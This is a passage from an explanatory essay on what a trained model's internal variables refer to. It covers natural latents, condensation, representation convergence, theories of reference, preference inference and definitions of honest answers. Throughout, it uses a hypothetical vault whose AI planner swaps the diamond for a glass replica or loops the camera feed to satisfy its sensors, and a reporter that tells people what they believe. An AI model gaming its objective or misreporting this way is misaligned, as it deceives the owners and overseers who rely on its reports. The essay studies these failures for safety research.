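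Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable also mediates between the parts, as it will if his model fully explains how they are related. Alice's natural latent is then a function of his. Conversely, if Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of whatever mediating latent Bob uses, it must satisfy the redundancy condition. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each is a function of the other.

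This doesn't contradict the results on rotation. If size and brightness together form a natural latent, so do u₁ and u₂ together, because each pair determines the other. The theorem ensures that Bob's model contains the same information as Alice's, but not that it divides the information into the same variables. To single out size, Alice would need two parts of the world that have size in common but not brightness.

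### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. Let the two parts be the first 500 flips and the last 500. (A single flip reveals little about the bias, so redundancy would fail if each flip were a separate part.)

The bias meets the mediation condition exactly. If the first half contains 350 heads, an observer who doesn't know the bias will raise the probability of heads on the next flip from 0.50 to about 0.70, while one who already knows the bias is 0.70 will keep the probability at 0.70.

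Redundancy holds only approximately. With a bias of 0.70, the share of heads in 500 flips has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so either half gives a good estimate of the bias but not its exact value.

A second model has no variable for the bias. It only counts heads, and after h heads in n flips it gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Its predictions are identical to the first model's. Its count after 500 flips mediates between the halves, because the order of the earlier flips doesn't matter. A count of 350 also implies that the bias is about 0.70, give or take 0.02. The second model therefore contains something close to the bias, even though nobody put it there.

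The same is true of any other model that makes these predictions and has a latent variable Λ that mediates between the halves. Let F be some fact about the first half. Then

$$H(F \mid \Lambda) = H(F \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le H(F \mid X_2)$$

The equality holds because, once Λ is known, the second half adds no information about the first. So Λ must carry at least as much information about the first half as the second half does.

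| Fact about the first 500 flips | Information in it | Uncertainty left after seeing the other 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether at least half were heads | 1 bit | About 0.08 bits |
| Share of heads, to the nearest tenth | About 3.4 bits | About 0.65 bits |

The last column is also an upper limit on the uncertainty that Λ can leave. Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar example with two batches of 1,000 flips, where knowing the majority in one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Their general theorem gives an upper limit of the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits here.

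### Diamonds, trees and persons

Many everyday objects look like good candidates for natural latents. An informal companion piece, also called *Natural Latents*, suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs. Something similar might be true of trees. For a single object, the two parts can be the object at two different times. Wentworth and Lorell expect a natural latent wherever some features of a system persist while the details are scrambled, which seems to describe a diamond's crystal structure and perhaps a person's character. Natural latents would then make more precise Lewis's idea that some referents are more natural than others.

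Whether the theorem covers "diamond" depends on the parts. If they are images from two cameras, neither image distinguishes diamond from a perfect glass replica. The difference fails the redundancy condition, so the planner's model may not contain it. If the parts are a scratch test and a heat-conduction test, either one reveals the difference. The designers would then have better reason to expect a matching variable in any model that predicts both tests, though they would still have to find it.

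When exceptions are rare, the approximate version of the theorem is weaker than it may look. Suppose one in every 100 shiny stones is glass. Whether a shiny stone is a diamond then carries only about 0.08 bits of information. A guarantee that two variables agree to within 0.12 bits would hold even if one tracked diamonds and the other shiny stones. If training included no glass, the two variables are exact functions of each other. A planner can then make glass common by choosing the plan with the replica.

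Human concepts may also fail the conditions. In Demski's example of depression, a single symptom leaves a lot of doubt about whether someone is depressed, so "depression" is not redundant across the symptoms. This fits his observation that a better model might have no such variable. And the theorem applies only to parts of the world where the person and the AI make the same predictions, but people often use an AI because it predicts better than they do.

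In 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts* complained that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to a few examples, such as gases, dogs, coins and trees, and connect the mathematics to them too loosely. They rarely discuss concepts such as friendship or goodness, which matter more for human values. The article proposes a standard set of test cases, including balls in general and one particular ball, dogs in general and one particular dog, oranges, a volume of gas, monogamy and consciousness. A commenter suggested adding chairs, which vary so much physically that perhaps all they have in common is that one person can sit on them. Another proposed honesty, and a third replied that calling something dishonest already judges it to be bad. The complaint is fair. The coin is easy because someone has already specified its parts and probabilities, which nobody has done for a person.

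### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed a rival theory called condensation, which divides a model's information into many latent variables. Demski's 2025 introduction, *Condensation*, explains it using the example of an information desk. The clerk answers questions by consulting notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to keep the pile of notebooks small for every possible set of questions.

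For example, suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take 10 pages to explain, and four of those pages cover the same material on differential equations.

| Filing system | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each subject | 10 | 20 |
| Everything in one notebook | 16 | 16 |
| One shared notebook of 4 pages and two of 6 | 10 | 16 |

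Only the last system is as good as possible in both columns. In the formal theory, the answers are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The size of a notebook is its entropy given the notebooks that have more tags and that the clerk always fetches with it. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the total size of the notebooks fetched equals the entropy of the answers. If the answers are many flips of a biased coin, the notebook with every tag contains the bias, and each flip has its own small notebook.

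Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables must approximately correspond. Natural latents are a special case in which a single notebook holds everything the parts share. Condensation can also match separate pieces of two models, but it separates information only by which questions that information helps answer. If size and brightness affect exactly the same pixels, they belong in the same notebook, and the rotation problem remains within it.

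*Condensation and relevance* describes the appeal of such a system as local relevance, meaning that a typical question requires only a small part of the stored information. Demski also lists as weaknesses that some sets of variables have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rules for fetching notebooks are hard to justify except by their results.

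In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat describes a more complicated example with many biased dice, in which each observation might be the sum of two rolls. The bias of each die becomes a separate latent variable if it affects enough observations and no two dice affect nearly the same ones. He calls for less artificial examples, and a picture of a tree shows why they are difficult. One latent variable might describe the tree's overall position and another the shape of a branch. The two variables separate cleanly if the branch is small, because an observer can work out the tree's position without looking at the branch, but they don't if the branch is a large part of the tree. For such cases, Eisenstat expects a weaker result, in which a few variables in one model together determine each variable in the other.

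### Do trained networks converge?

Natural latents and condensation specify conditions under which models must share variables. Researchers have also compared trained networks directly. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, whether the networks learn from images or text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

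Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours, the other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. They found that agreement rose with the ability of the language model. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues reran the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a typical pair of models agreed on 13.5% of neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance.

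*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for statistical reasons. Some measures of similarity rise with a network's width even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers has more chances to find a good one. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole arrangement of the items, but stayed near 0.85 for agreement about neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

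Koepke and colleagues doubted even that. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, agreement fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. They concluded that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently. However, agreement stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection.

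*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which items a model links from how far apart it places them. It compares models on each item's neighbours and on the shortest network of links that connects all the items. The models converged on the links in both comparisons, but much less on the distances.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies conflict largely because they measure different things. Looking for ten neighbours in a larger collection requires finer distinctions, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. About 88% of the shared links in the connecting networks join an item to its nearest neighbour, so that measure adds little. The way Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best layers can remove the trend in overall geometry. Shi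 and colleagues therefore leave open whether the overall geometry converges. The claim that models agree on coarse similarities is better supported, and such agreement would help someone looking for a "stone" variable more than someone who needs to tell diamond from glass.

These studies compared models of images, video and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for the world models that planners use.

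Even similar geometry would not show what the variables refer to, because all these measures compare networks with each other rather than with real objects such as diamonds. If two networks learn from pictures in which every shiny stone is a diamond, their representations may match perfectly while both track shininess. Representations that match on one set of inputs can also differ on another, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out, and a planner may choose plans that lead to situations unlike those in the comparison.

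Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to the disjunction problem. Finding the same pattern in a second network does not help decide whether an internal state represents "diamond" or "diamond or glass". They propose looking at what the state does within the network, including which other parts use it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

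## Causal and teleosemantic theories applied to trained models

Comparing two networks can show that they share a variable, but not what the variable stands for. Philosophers developed theories of reference to explain what representations stand for in people, frogs and bacteria, but the theories can also be applied to trained models. Suppose a world model has learned to predict the images from the vault's camera, and one of its latent variables is active whenever the camera shows a diamond. The planner then learns to loop an old recording or put a glass replica on the pedestal, and the variable is active in both cases. The variable is now wrong if it refers to the diamond, but still right if it refers to a pattern in the camera image.

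### Words that borrow their referents

The best-known causal argument about AI concerns words rather than internal variables. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) compares Luke, a logic student who writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with ants whose trails happen to form the same sentence. Luke's sentence is about Peano, even though it was Gödel who proved the result, while the ants' trails are not about anyone. Luke may have read only one sentence about Peano, and a false one, so what he knows can't explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

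A language model that learned from the same sentence may be in the same position as Luke. Sceptics object that the model receives only strings of symbols, and that the arrangement of symbols can't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people wrote these strings using words that already referred to things. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to use the screen competently, most people would presumably accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano.

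It is less clear whether a language model belongs to the speech community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that, for Kripke, a speaker borrows a name's referent only if they intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, since children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a language model can have even an implicit intention of this kind.

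They also describe several rival views. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that AI systems' words refer. Like Mandelkern and Linzen, they are externalists, who hold that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. But they argue that the standard externalist theories have "crippling anthropocentric biases" and do not apply to language models. Patrick Butlin accepts the externalist argument for chatbots but not for bare language models. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think that language models are outside the community but their words still refer, because the models are sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

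If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model that reports "the diamond is in the vault" when there is only glass has said something false about a diamond. The same is true of a human simulator, whose words refer even when it repeats a mistaken person's beliefs. This kind of reference is easy to achieve, so it does little to protect the vault's owner from false reports.

The argument does not carry over easily to the latent variable, because nobody used the variable before the model did and no community corrects its use. If the designers label it "diamond", the label gets its referent from English, but the variable may still track something else. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the natural language they use. That might extend to a variable that controls when a language model writes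 "diamond", but a model trained only on camera images has no words whose meanings it could inherit.

A causal theory could also apply to the variable directly. On Evans's account of names, the referent would be the dominant source of the variable's information, which during training was the real diamond. If the camera feed were replaced with a looped recording, the variable would still refer to the diamond, because the recorded images came from it, but the variable would be out of date. A glass replica, however, would be a new source. If the model kept learning from images of the replica for years, the variable might come to refer to the glass, much as "Madagascar" came to refer to the island. The variable's activity would then no longer be a mistake, but the owner would be no closer to having a diamond. The theory must also explain why the source is the diamond and not the light on the lens.

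### What a variable was optimized to reflect

Demski adopted a form of teleosemantics in *Teleosemantics!* (2023). He holds that a symbol means whatever it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". He had been puzzled about why a map is about a city, and not the other way round. Shared information can't explain this, because it is symmetric:

$$I(\text{map};\text{city}) = I(\text{city};\text{map})$$

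The difference is that the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the city. Demski also rejects the view that beliefs are about whatever they fit best. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks she is in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of her surroundings, and a theory based on fit has trouble explaining how that picture can still be about those surroundings.

Lies are a problem for Demski's own account, because a liar does not choose her words for accuracy. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he answers that the wider community maintains the meanings of words by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. If someone says "wire" when he means a hose, others will correct him. This answer works for public words but again leaves out a network's private variables.

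That article mainly replies to James Diacoumis, who had objected that nothing ever optimized Swampman's thoughts. Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimized". In the historical sense, some process must have done the optimizing. In the structural sense, a thing's features need only be well explained by supposing that they serve a purpose. Under the structural sense, Swampman's thoughts are meaningful, but so are gas molecules that spell out "1+1=2" by chance. The historical sense excludes both the gas and Swampman's first thoughts, although his brain would soon start correcting his thoughts as he looked around. Demski regards the choice as largely a matter of which cases one wants to count.

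One commenter in the discussion proposes a criterion that would count Swampman but not the gas. It requires one mechanism that produces a signal and another that uses it, whether or not either has a history. The commenter concedes that, without a history, many different users might fit the same signal. Another commenter argues that Swampman does have an optimizer, the philosopher who devised the story, because most randomly formed people would talk nonsense and the philosopher selected one with sensible thoughts.

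A case like Swampman could easily arise with trained networks. Suppose two laboratories train networks from the same starting weights, one on footage of diamonds and the other on footage of glass replicas. The images match pixel for pixel, and the two networks end up with the same weights. If reference depends on training history, including which objects were filmed, one network's variable refers to diamonds and the other's to glass. On the structural view, the two variables mean the same thing. Either way, planners that use these networks in the same vault will choose the same plans.

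This is Putnam's Twin Earth with networks instead of people. Chalmers recognizes that such cases make it hard to read a system's thoughts from its internal workings alone. One option he suggests is to use narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. A description such as "the clear liquid around here" can often replace "water" without much loss. For the two networks, the description might be "the thing on the pedestal that looks like this". This is more useful for predicting the planner's behaviour, and it shows why the replica is dangerous.

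### Is the variable about the image?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether anything inside a language model can be about the world without a human interpreter. They argue that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and learning or selection gave it the function of doing so. The information can come through other people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. Text about uranium could do the same for a language model.

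The function is harder to establish. Training on text prediction rewards a model for getting the next word right, which is a standard within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish the immediate function of predicting words from broader functions that a model might also acquire, such as describing the world accurately.

They illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary device that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does over a lifetime. A model trained to predict the next stretch of the recording would link words to sights and movements far better than any language model, but it would still only be predicting a recording. They make the same point about cameras in a 2026 post on the paper by Coelho Mollo and Millière, where they say that a model that receives pixels needs the right learning history to represent more than "patterns in pixel space".

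The vault's world model is a small version of this device. If o is a camera image, a an action, and θ the network's weights, each training step changes the weights roughly in proportion to

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$$

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the next image more probable, and it is computed only from images, actions and weights. On a strict reading of Demski's definition, the variable has been optimized to reflect what the camera will show, so it is correct about both the replica and the looped recording.

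This conclusion may be too hasty. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) warn against inferring how a system works from what it was trained to achieve. Evolution selected for reproduction, but it produced creatures that track the truth about some things because doing so helped them reproduce. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar case, a network trained only on written moves from the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of the board, plausibly because that was the most efficient way to predict legal moves.

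In the parallel camera case, the diamond disappears from the image when a guard walks in front of the camera, but a good model predicts that it will reappear. A variable that stays active while the guard is in the way carries information about something that persists after it leaves the image. On Shea's account, the variable could represent an object on the pedestal, because tracking the object explains how the model predicts well. Neander's condition about means and ends seems to favour the image as what the variable represents, because the model tracks objects as a means of predicting light. The frog differs because its response to light evolved as a means of responding to flies.

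Shea's account seems the better guide here, because the model's success is hard to explain without referring to the object. But it supports only the content "object that looks like a diamond", because nothing in the training depended on whether the object was diamond or glass. The variable would therefore be in error if a looped recording hid an empty pedestal, but not if the replica stood in the diamond's place.

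### Action, more sensors and human feedback

Training a robot to act might make the variable refer to the diamond. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an agent in a virtual world that learned the names of unfamiliar objects, such as "dax", and was then rewarded for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". Because its success depended on the objects in that world, they have little doubt that its states referred to them. In 2026 they extended the argument to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, some of whose states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Attaching a robot body to a finished language model would not be enough to establish this kind of reference.

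A commenter on the 2026 post objected that engineers also tune an ordinary controller, such as one that regulates temperature, until it behaves successfully. In both cases a human judges success. For the vault, the basis of that judgement matters. If the robot's score comes from a camera, a glass replica earns the same score as a diamond during training. If the robot has to cut glass with the stone, a glass replica fails, but a sapphire would pass. The variable might then refer to any sufficiently hard stone, just as the frog's signal might refer to anything small, dark and moving.

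More sensors also help, because a model that must predict a heat probe's readings as well as a camera's can predict better if it distinguishes diamond from glass. But the training data would still fit the interpretation that the variable refers to "whatever produces these two readings." Fodor's answer to the distance problem relied on the endless ways people can recognize a horse, whereas a vault has a fixed set of sensors. The case for reference to diamonds would be stronger if the designers kept adding new kinds of sensor and the model kept connecting them to the same variable, which resembles the requirement Dretske once proposed for animals.

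Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument mainly on later training with human feedback. People rate a chatbot's answers partly for truthfulness, and training strengthens whatever internal states lead to better ratings. They argue that this gives those states the function of helping the model give true answers. As with the beaver's tail slap, the states can have this function without performing it reliably.

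Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the right kind of grounding to ask about but says the problem is still unsolved. People depend on others for most of what they can think about, so it is not a decisive objection that the link to the world belongs to the human raters and not to the model. A worse problem for the vault is that training rewards what the raters believe, even when a replica has fooled them, as in Yudkowsky's example of the strawberry and the button. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore most convincing for questions that raters can check.

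The table compares these kinds of training. In the last two columns, the diamond is gone and the variable is active anyway.

| What training rewards | Plausible referent | Glass replica | Looped recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the camera image | A diamond-like image or object | Correct | Depends on the theory |
| Predicting the camera and a heat probe | Whatever produces both readings | Error | Error |
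| Cutting glass with the stone | Any stone hard enough | Error | Error |
| Answers that raters approve | A diamond, or what raters take for one | Depends on the theory | Depends on the theory |

### Interpretations that make the teacher right

There are logical reasons to doubt that designers could avoid these disputes by training a translator. The translator would work like a dictionary, assigning each English word to some part of the predictor and reading its answers from there. The doubt applies even if training could guarantee that the translator always reports what its dictionary implies.

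The training data are a teacher's answers, and training searches for a dictionary from words to the predictor's variables that makes those answers true. The predictor provides no feedback when the dictionary maps a word to the wrong variable. As in Putnam's argument, many dictionaries may therefore fit the answers equally well, including some that assign "diamond" to a variable for something else.

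Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no variables that have nothing to do with diamonds, each on at random half the time. With 15 labelled cases, each variable has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching every label, so about 30 of them will match by accident. With 40 cases, the chance that even one matches is about one in a million. But a translator that can combine variables can nearly always reproduce all 40 labels with a weighted sum of 40 of these variables, using freely chosen weights.

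New cases would expose most of these accidents, but not a translator that predicts what the teacher will say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. Logicians know how to construct an interpretation for any consistent set of sentences, and a large network has plenty of parts to build one from. Such a translator never contradicts its dictionary, but it is no more useful than a human simulator.

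*ELK Thought Dump* compares the problem to radical interpretation, in which a hypothetical interpreter knows every relevant fact except what a language means. That interpreter could check the physical state of the vault, but the designers have no such facts to train on, so they need other constraints.

Lewis's preference for natural referents suggests penalizing complicated dictionaries. Designers could also change the part of the predictor that supposedly means "the diamond is there" and check that its forecasts change accordingly. Or they could trace each variable back to its first appearance in training, as Kripke traced a name back to its first use. These methods would rule out many contrived dictionaries, but they wouldn't help if the predictor had no variable that distinguished diamond from glass, because then even the best dictionary would have nothing to assign to the word "diamond".

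### When does a network believe something?

Even a variable that clearly refers to diamonds might not be a belief about them. Chalmers distinguishes a concept from an attitude to a proposition. If the concepts "diamond" and "vault" are both active, the system may be predicting that the diamond is in the vault, aiming to put it there, or just considering the possibility. He proposes "thought logging", a running record of which propositions a system believes, wants or supposes, and how confidently.

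He divides the evidence about what a state represents into information (what activates the state) and use (what the state then does). These can support different conclusions about what the state represents. Researchers found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. But other bridges can activate the feature too. Similarly, glass might activate the vault's variable even if the variable's effects on the model's forecasts were appropriate only for diamond.

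Tests of use can also mislead. Researchers altered the network GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and its output then included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests a changed belief. But the altered network did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower's name. Chalmers concludes that the method had not found a robust representation of the fact.

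Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about questions on which the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent answers when the wording changes or when someone combines or negates sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works for different subjects.
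- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

They had earlier tested probes that other researchers had trained to distinguish true sentences from false ones. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not", so the probes had not found a general marker of truth. Coherence alone is also not enough to identify such a marker, because "most Westerners believe this sentence" can give answers nearly as coherent as those for "this sentence is true".

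In the vault, these standards would expose a variable that works only in certain lighting, or one that has no effect on the planner's forecasts. They are less likely to expose one that tracks what a well-informed observer would believe, because such a variable could be accurate in every case the designers can check, as well as coherent, uniform and useful for predicting what people will say. The standards are better for identifying a variable that functions as a belief than for determining what that belief is about.

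In a 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call for a theory of content for neural networks that distinguishes representation from mere correlation, explains error, and predicts the effects of altering a network's internal states. They also suspect that the contents may be partly or wholly alien, because training may favour distinctions that people don't make. A network might then have good beliefs about the pedestal but none about a diamond.

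### Referring to the diamond and pursuing it

Suppose everyone agrees with the owner that the variable refers to the diamond. Its activation by the glass replica is then an error. But the planner's objective is to make the variable active, and the replica does this more reliably than a guard, so the planner still chooses the replica. A theory of reference explains why the result is a mistake, but does not give the planner a reason to avoid it.

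A planner can also behave safely when its variable has the wrong referent. If the variable refers only to camera images, the planner would still protect the diamond if posting a guard were the only plan available to it. Designers therefore need to know what would make the variable active under the plans the planner can consider, and they cannot learn this just from knowing what the variable refers to.

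Demski's account suggests where the planner goes wrong. In *Teleosemantics!*, he notes that an honest speaker chooses her words to fit the world and does not change the world to fit her words. The planner with the replica instead chooses a plan because the plan will activate its "diamond" variable, so its search acts on the variable as well as on the vault. The variable would stay accurate only if some other process kept correcting it against the vault and the planner had no incentive to interfere.

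Demski raises a similar worry that an agent that chooses everything it says for the consequences might never choose a statement for its accuracy. He doesn't think this follows, since an agent pursuing its own goals can still make accuracy a stable aim in particular situations, but he would like a more detailed account of how that works.

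## What can be proved about training on feedback

Designers who can't tell what a planner's variables refer to may still hope to make it behave well by rewarding the right actions and answers. Several proofs are relevant to whether this would work. Some concern what an agent's behaviour reveals about its goals and knowledge, and the most recent concerns how a system trained on feedback will answer questions that nobody can check.

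### Flipped values and flipped planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI could work out what a person values by watching what she does. They assumed that the AI already knows the environment and can predict her every action, so it only has to explain her behaviour using a reward function R and a planning method p. The planning method, which includes all her biases, turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy.

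Every reward function fits some planning method, because one possible method is to ignore the reward and follow π. A more troubling case starts from the correct explanation. Let −p be the method that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

So a person who wants the opposite of what she really wants, and plans in the opposite way, behaves exactly as she does. Suppose the owner of the vault posts a guard every night. At least four explanations fit:

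| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond to stay | Takes the best plan for his goal | Posts a guard |
| The diamond to disappear | Takes the worst plan for his goal | Posts a guard |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Posts a guard |
| To do whatever he in fact does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Posts a guard |

An AI that accepted the second explanation and then planned competently on his behalf would help the thieves. It could not correct its mistake by watching him in new situations, because the explanations predict the same behavior in every situation.

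A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the flipped explanation is about as simple as the correct one. They also argued that the correct explanation is probably more complex than the last two in the table, because it has to specify which of a person's habits are mistakes. For example, seeing irrelevant numbers changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program can reproduce that behaviour without classifying it as a bias.

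This last argument is a conjecture, and a critic replied that it proves too much. Any explanation in physics that uses laws and initial conditions could also be replaced with a bare list of everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The critic added that the correct account of a person might be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't solve the problem of the minus signs. A wrong sign wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to predict the owner, but an AI that acts for him has to get the sign right.

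Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that designers must add "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how they tend to reason. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One such assumption would be enough to exclude the flipped owner, but Armstrong expected slightly less absurd explanations to replace that one. Designers would have to keep excluding them until they had in effect specified the right explanation by hand.

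### What a capable agent must know

It is hard to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, even when the environment is known. If the agent's goal is known and it performs well, inferring what it knows about its environment is easier.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that must keep making good decisions after its surroundings change in ways it has been told about. They measured performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the agent has no regret under a large enough set of changes, one can reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects its utility from its decisions alone. If it has a little regret, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the regret.

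The proof infers the agent's model from the changes at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose a guard who can't see into the vault must bet on whether the diamond is there. He learns that, with probability q, somebody has just removed it. If he gave the diamond a probability p of being there before, he should now give it (1 − q)p, and he should change his bet when this drops below one half. A guard who switches at q = 0.375 must therefore have been using p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Similar tests with other variables recover the rest of his model.

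The theorem requires that the agent's decisions do not alter the things its utility depends on, as when it makes a prediction or a diagnosis. It also requires that the best decision depend on the state of the environment, and that the agent cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. Even then, the reconstruction fails in rare, finely balanced environments.

A planner fails the first requirement, because its plans affect the diamond. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act. Their environment has a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state, and pursues goals made up of as many as n steps. Its failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls below the best possible. Let P be the true probability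 that an action has a certain result. Anyone who can question the agent about enough goals can form an estimate P̂ that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each question is a choice between two goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes closes the vault door. The agent can press a left button and then succeed if the lever works at most k times in the next 100 pulls, or press a right button and succeed if it works more than k times. The button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If it presses the right button for every k below 70 and the left button from 70 up, the lever works about 70% of the time. For that probability and a failure rate of 10%, the formula limits the error to 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and to 0.02 for goals of up to 1,001.

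The guarantee does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, since they need no such model. It is also weak for rare events. With a failure rate of 10% and 101 steps, the permitted error for a one-in-a-thousand event is 0.0047, nearly five times its probability. An agent could therefore perform well without knowing anything about an unusual event such as a thief swapping the diamond for glass. In a small experiment, the method still worked when agents broke its assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

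The assumption that the agent sees the full state matters more for the vault. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed it and also allowed the agent to choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals are about the real states, so the agent has to know the odds of reaching them, although it may never find out whether it succeeded. If the goals are about observations instead, it can do well without knowing the hidden states. A planner that reliably achieved many goals involving the real diamond would therefore have to know how its actions affect diamonds, while one that reliably produced the right camera images might not.

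These results suggest that a capable enough agent contains information that designers could point at. But the proofs extract the information from the agent's choices, and do not show where the network stores it or whether the agent uses it to plan. They also start from a list of states the researchers wrote, so they leave open whether any single variable in the network stands for the diamond.

### Who can observe what

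If an agent knows whether the diamond is there, its developers could train it to tell them. Friedl and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to state the question behind the SmartVault mathematically. A causal influence diagram is a Bayesian network whose variables represent the environment, the agent's decisions, and the utility it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The diagram includes probabilities for every variable except the decisions, which depend on the agent's policy.

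In one example, an agent reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the causal diagram has arrows from sunshine to each measurement and from the measurements to the answer. The developers see the same reports but don't observe sunshine, so they can't base the agent's reward directly on it, and the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the reward.

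A variable is observable for someone if it is a direct input to that person's decision, and latent for them otherwise, so the same variable can be latent for one person and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846. The variables that matter for training are those latent for the developers. The agent may see more than they do, or make better use of the same data, as when a drone sends a person laser scans that only the drone can interpret.

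### Honest answers and true ones

A question in this framework names a variable Y, and the agent answers with a value y. The answer is truthful if Y really has that value. It is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable:

$$P_A(y \mid o) = \max_{y'} P_A(y' \mid o)$$

Here o is everything the agent observes when it answers, P_A is the probability according to its own model of its environment, and y′ ranges over the possible values of Y. The definition covers only the agent's best guess. An agent should say that the diamond is in the vault whether it gives that a 51% chance or a 99.99% chance, so the owner can't tell from the answer how confident the agent is, which he would want to know.

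Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show how an honest call can be false. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so he sometimes makes an honest but false call because he lacks information. Another has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them. His call is also honest, but it is false because he has a bad model of his situation.

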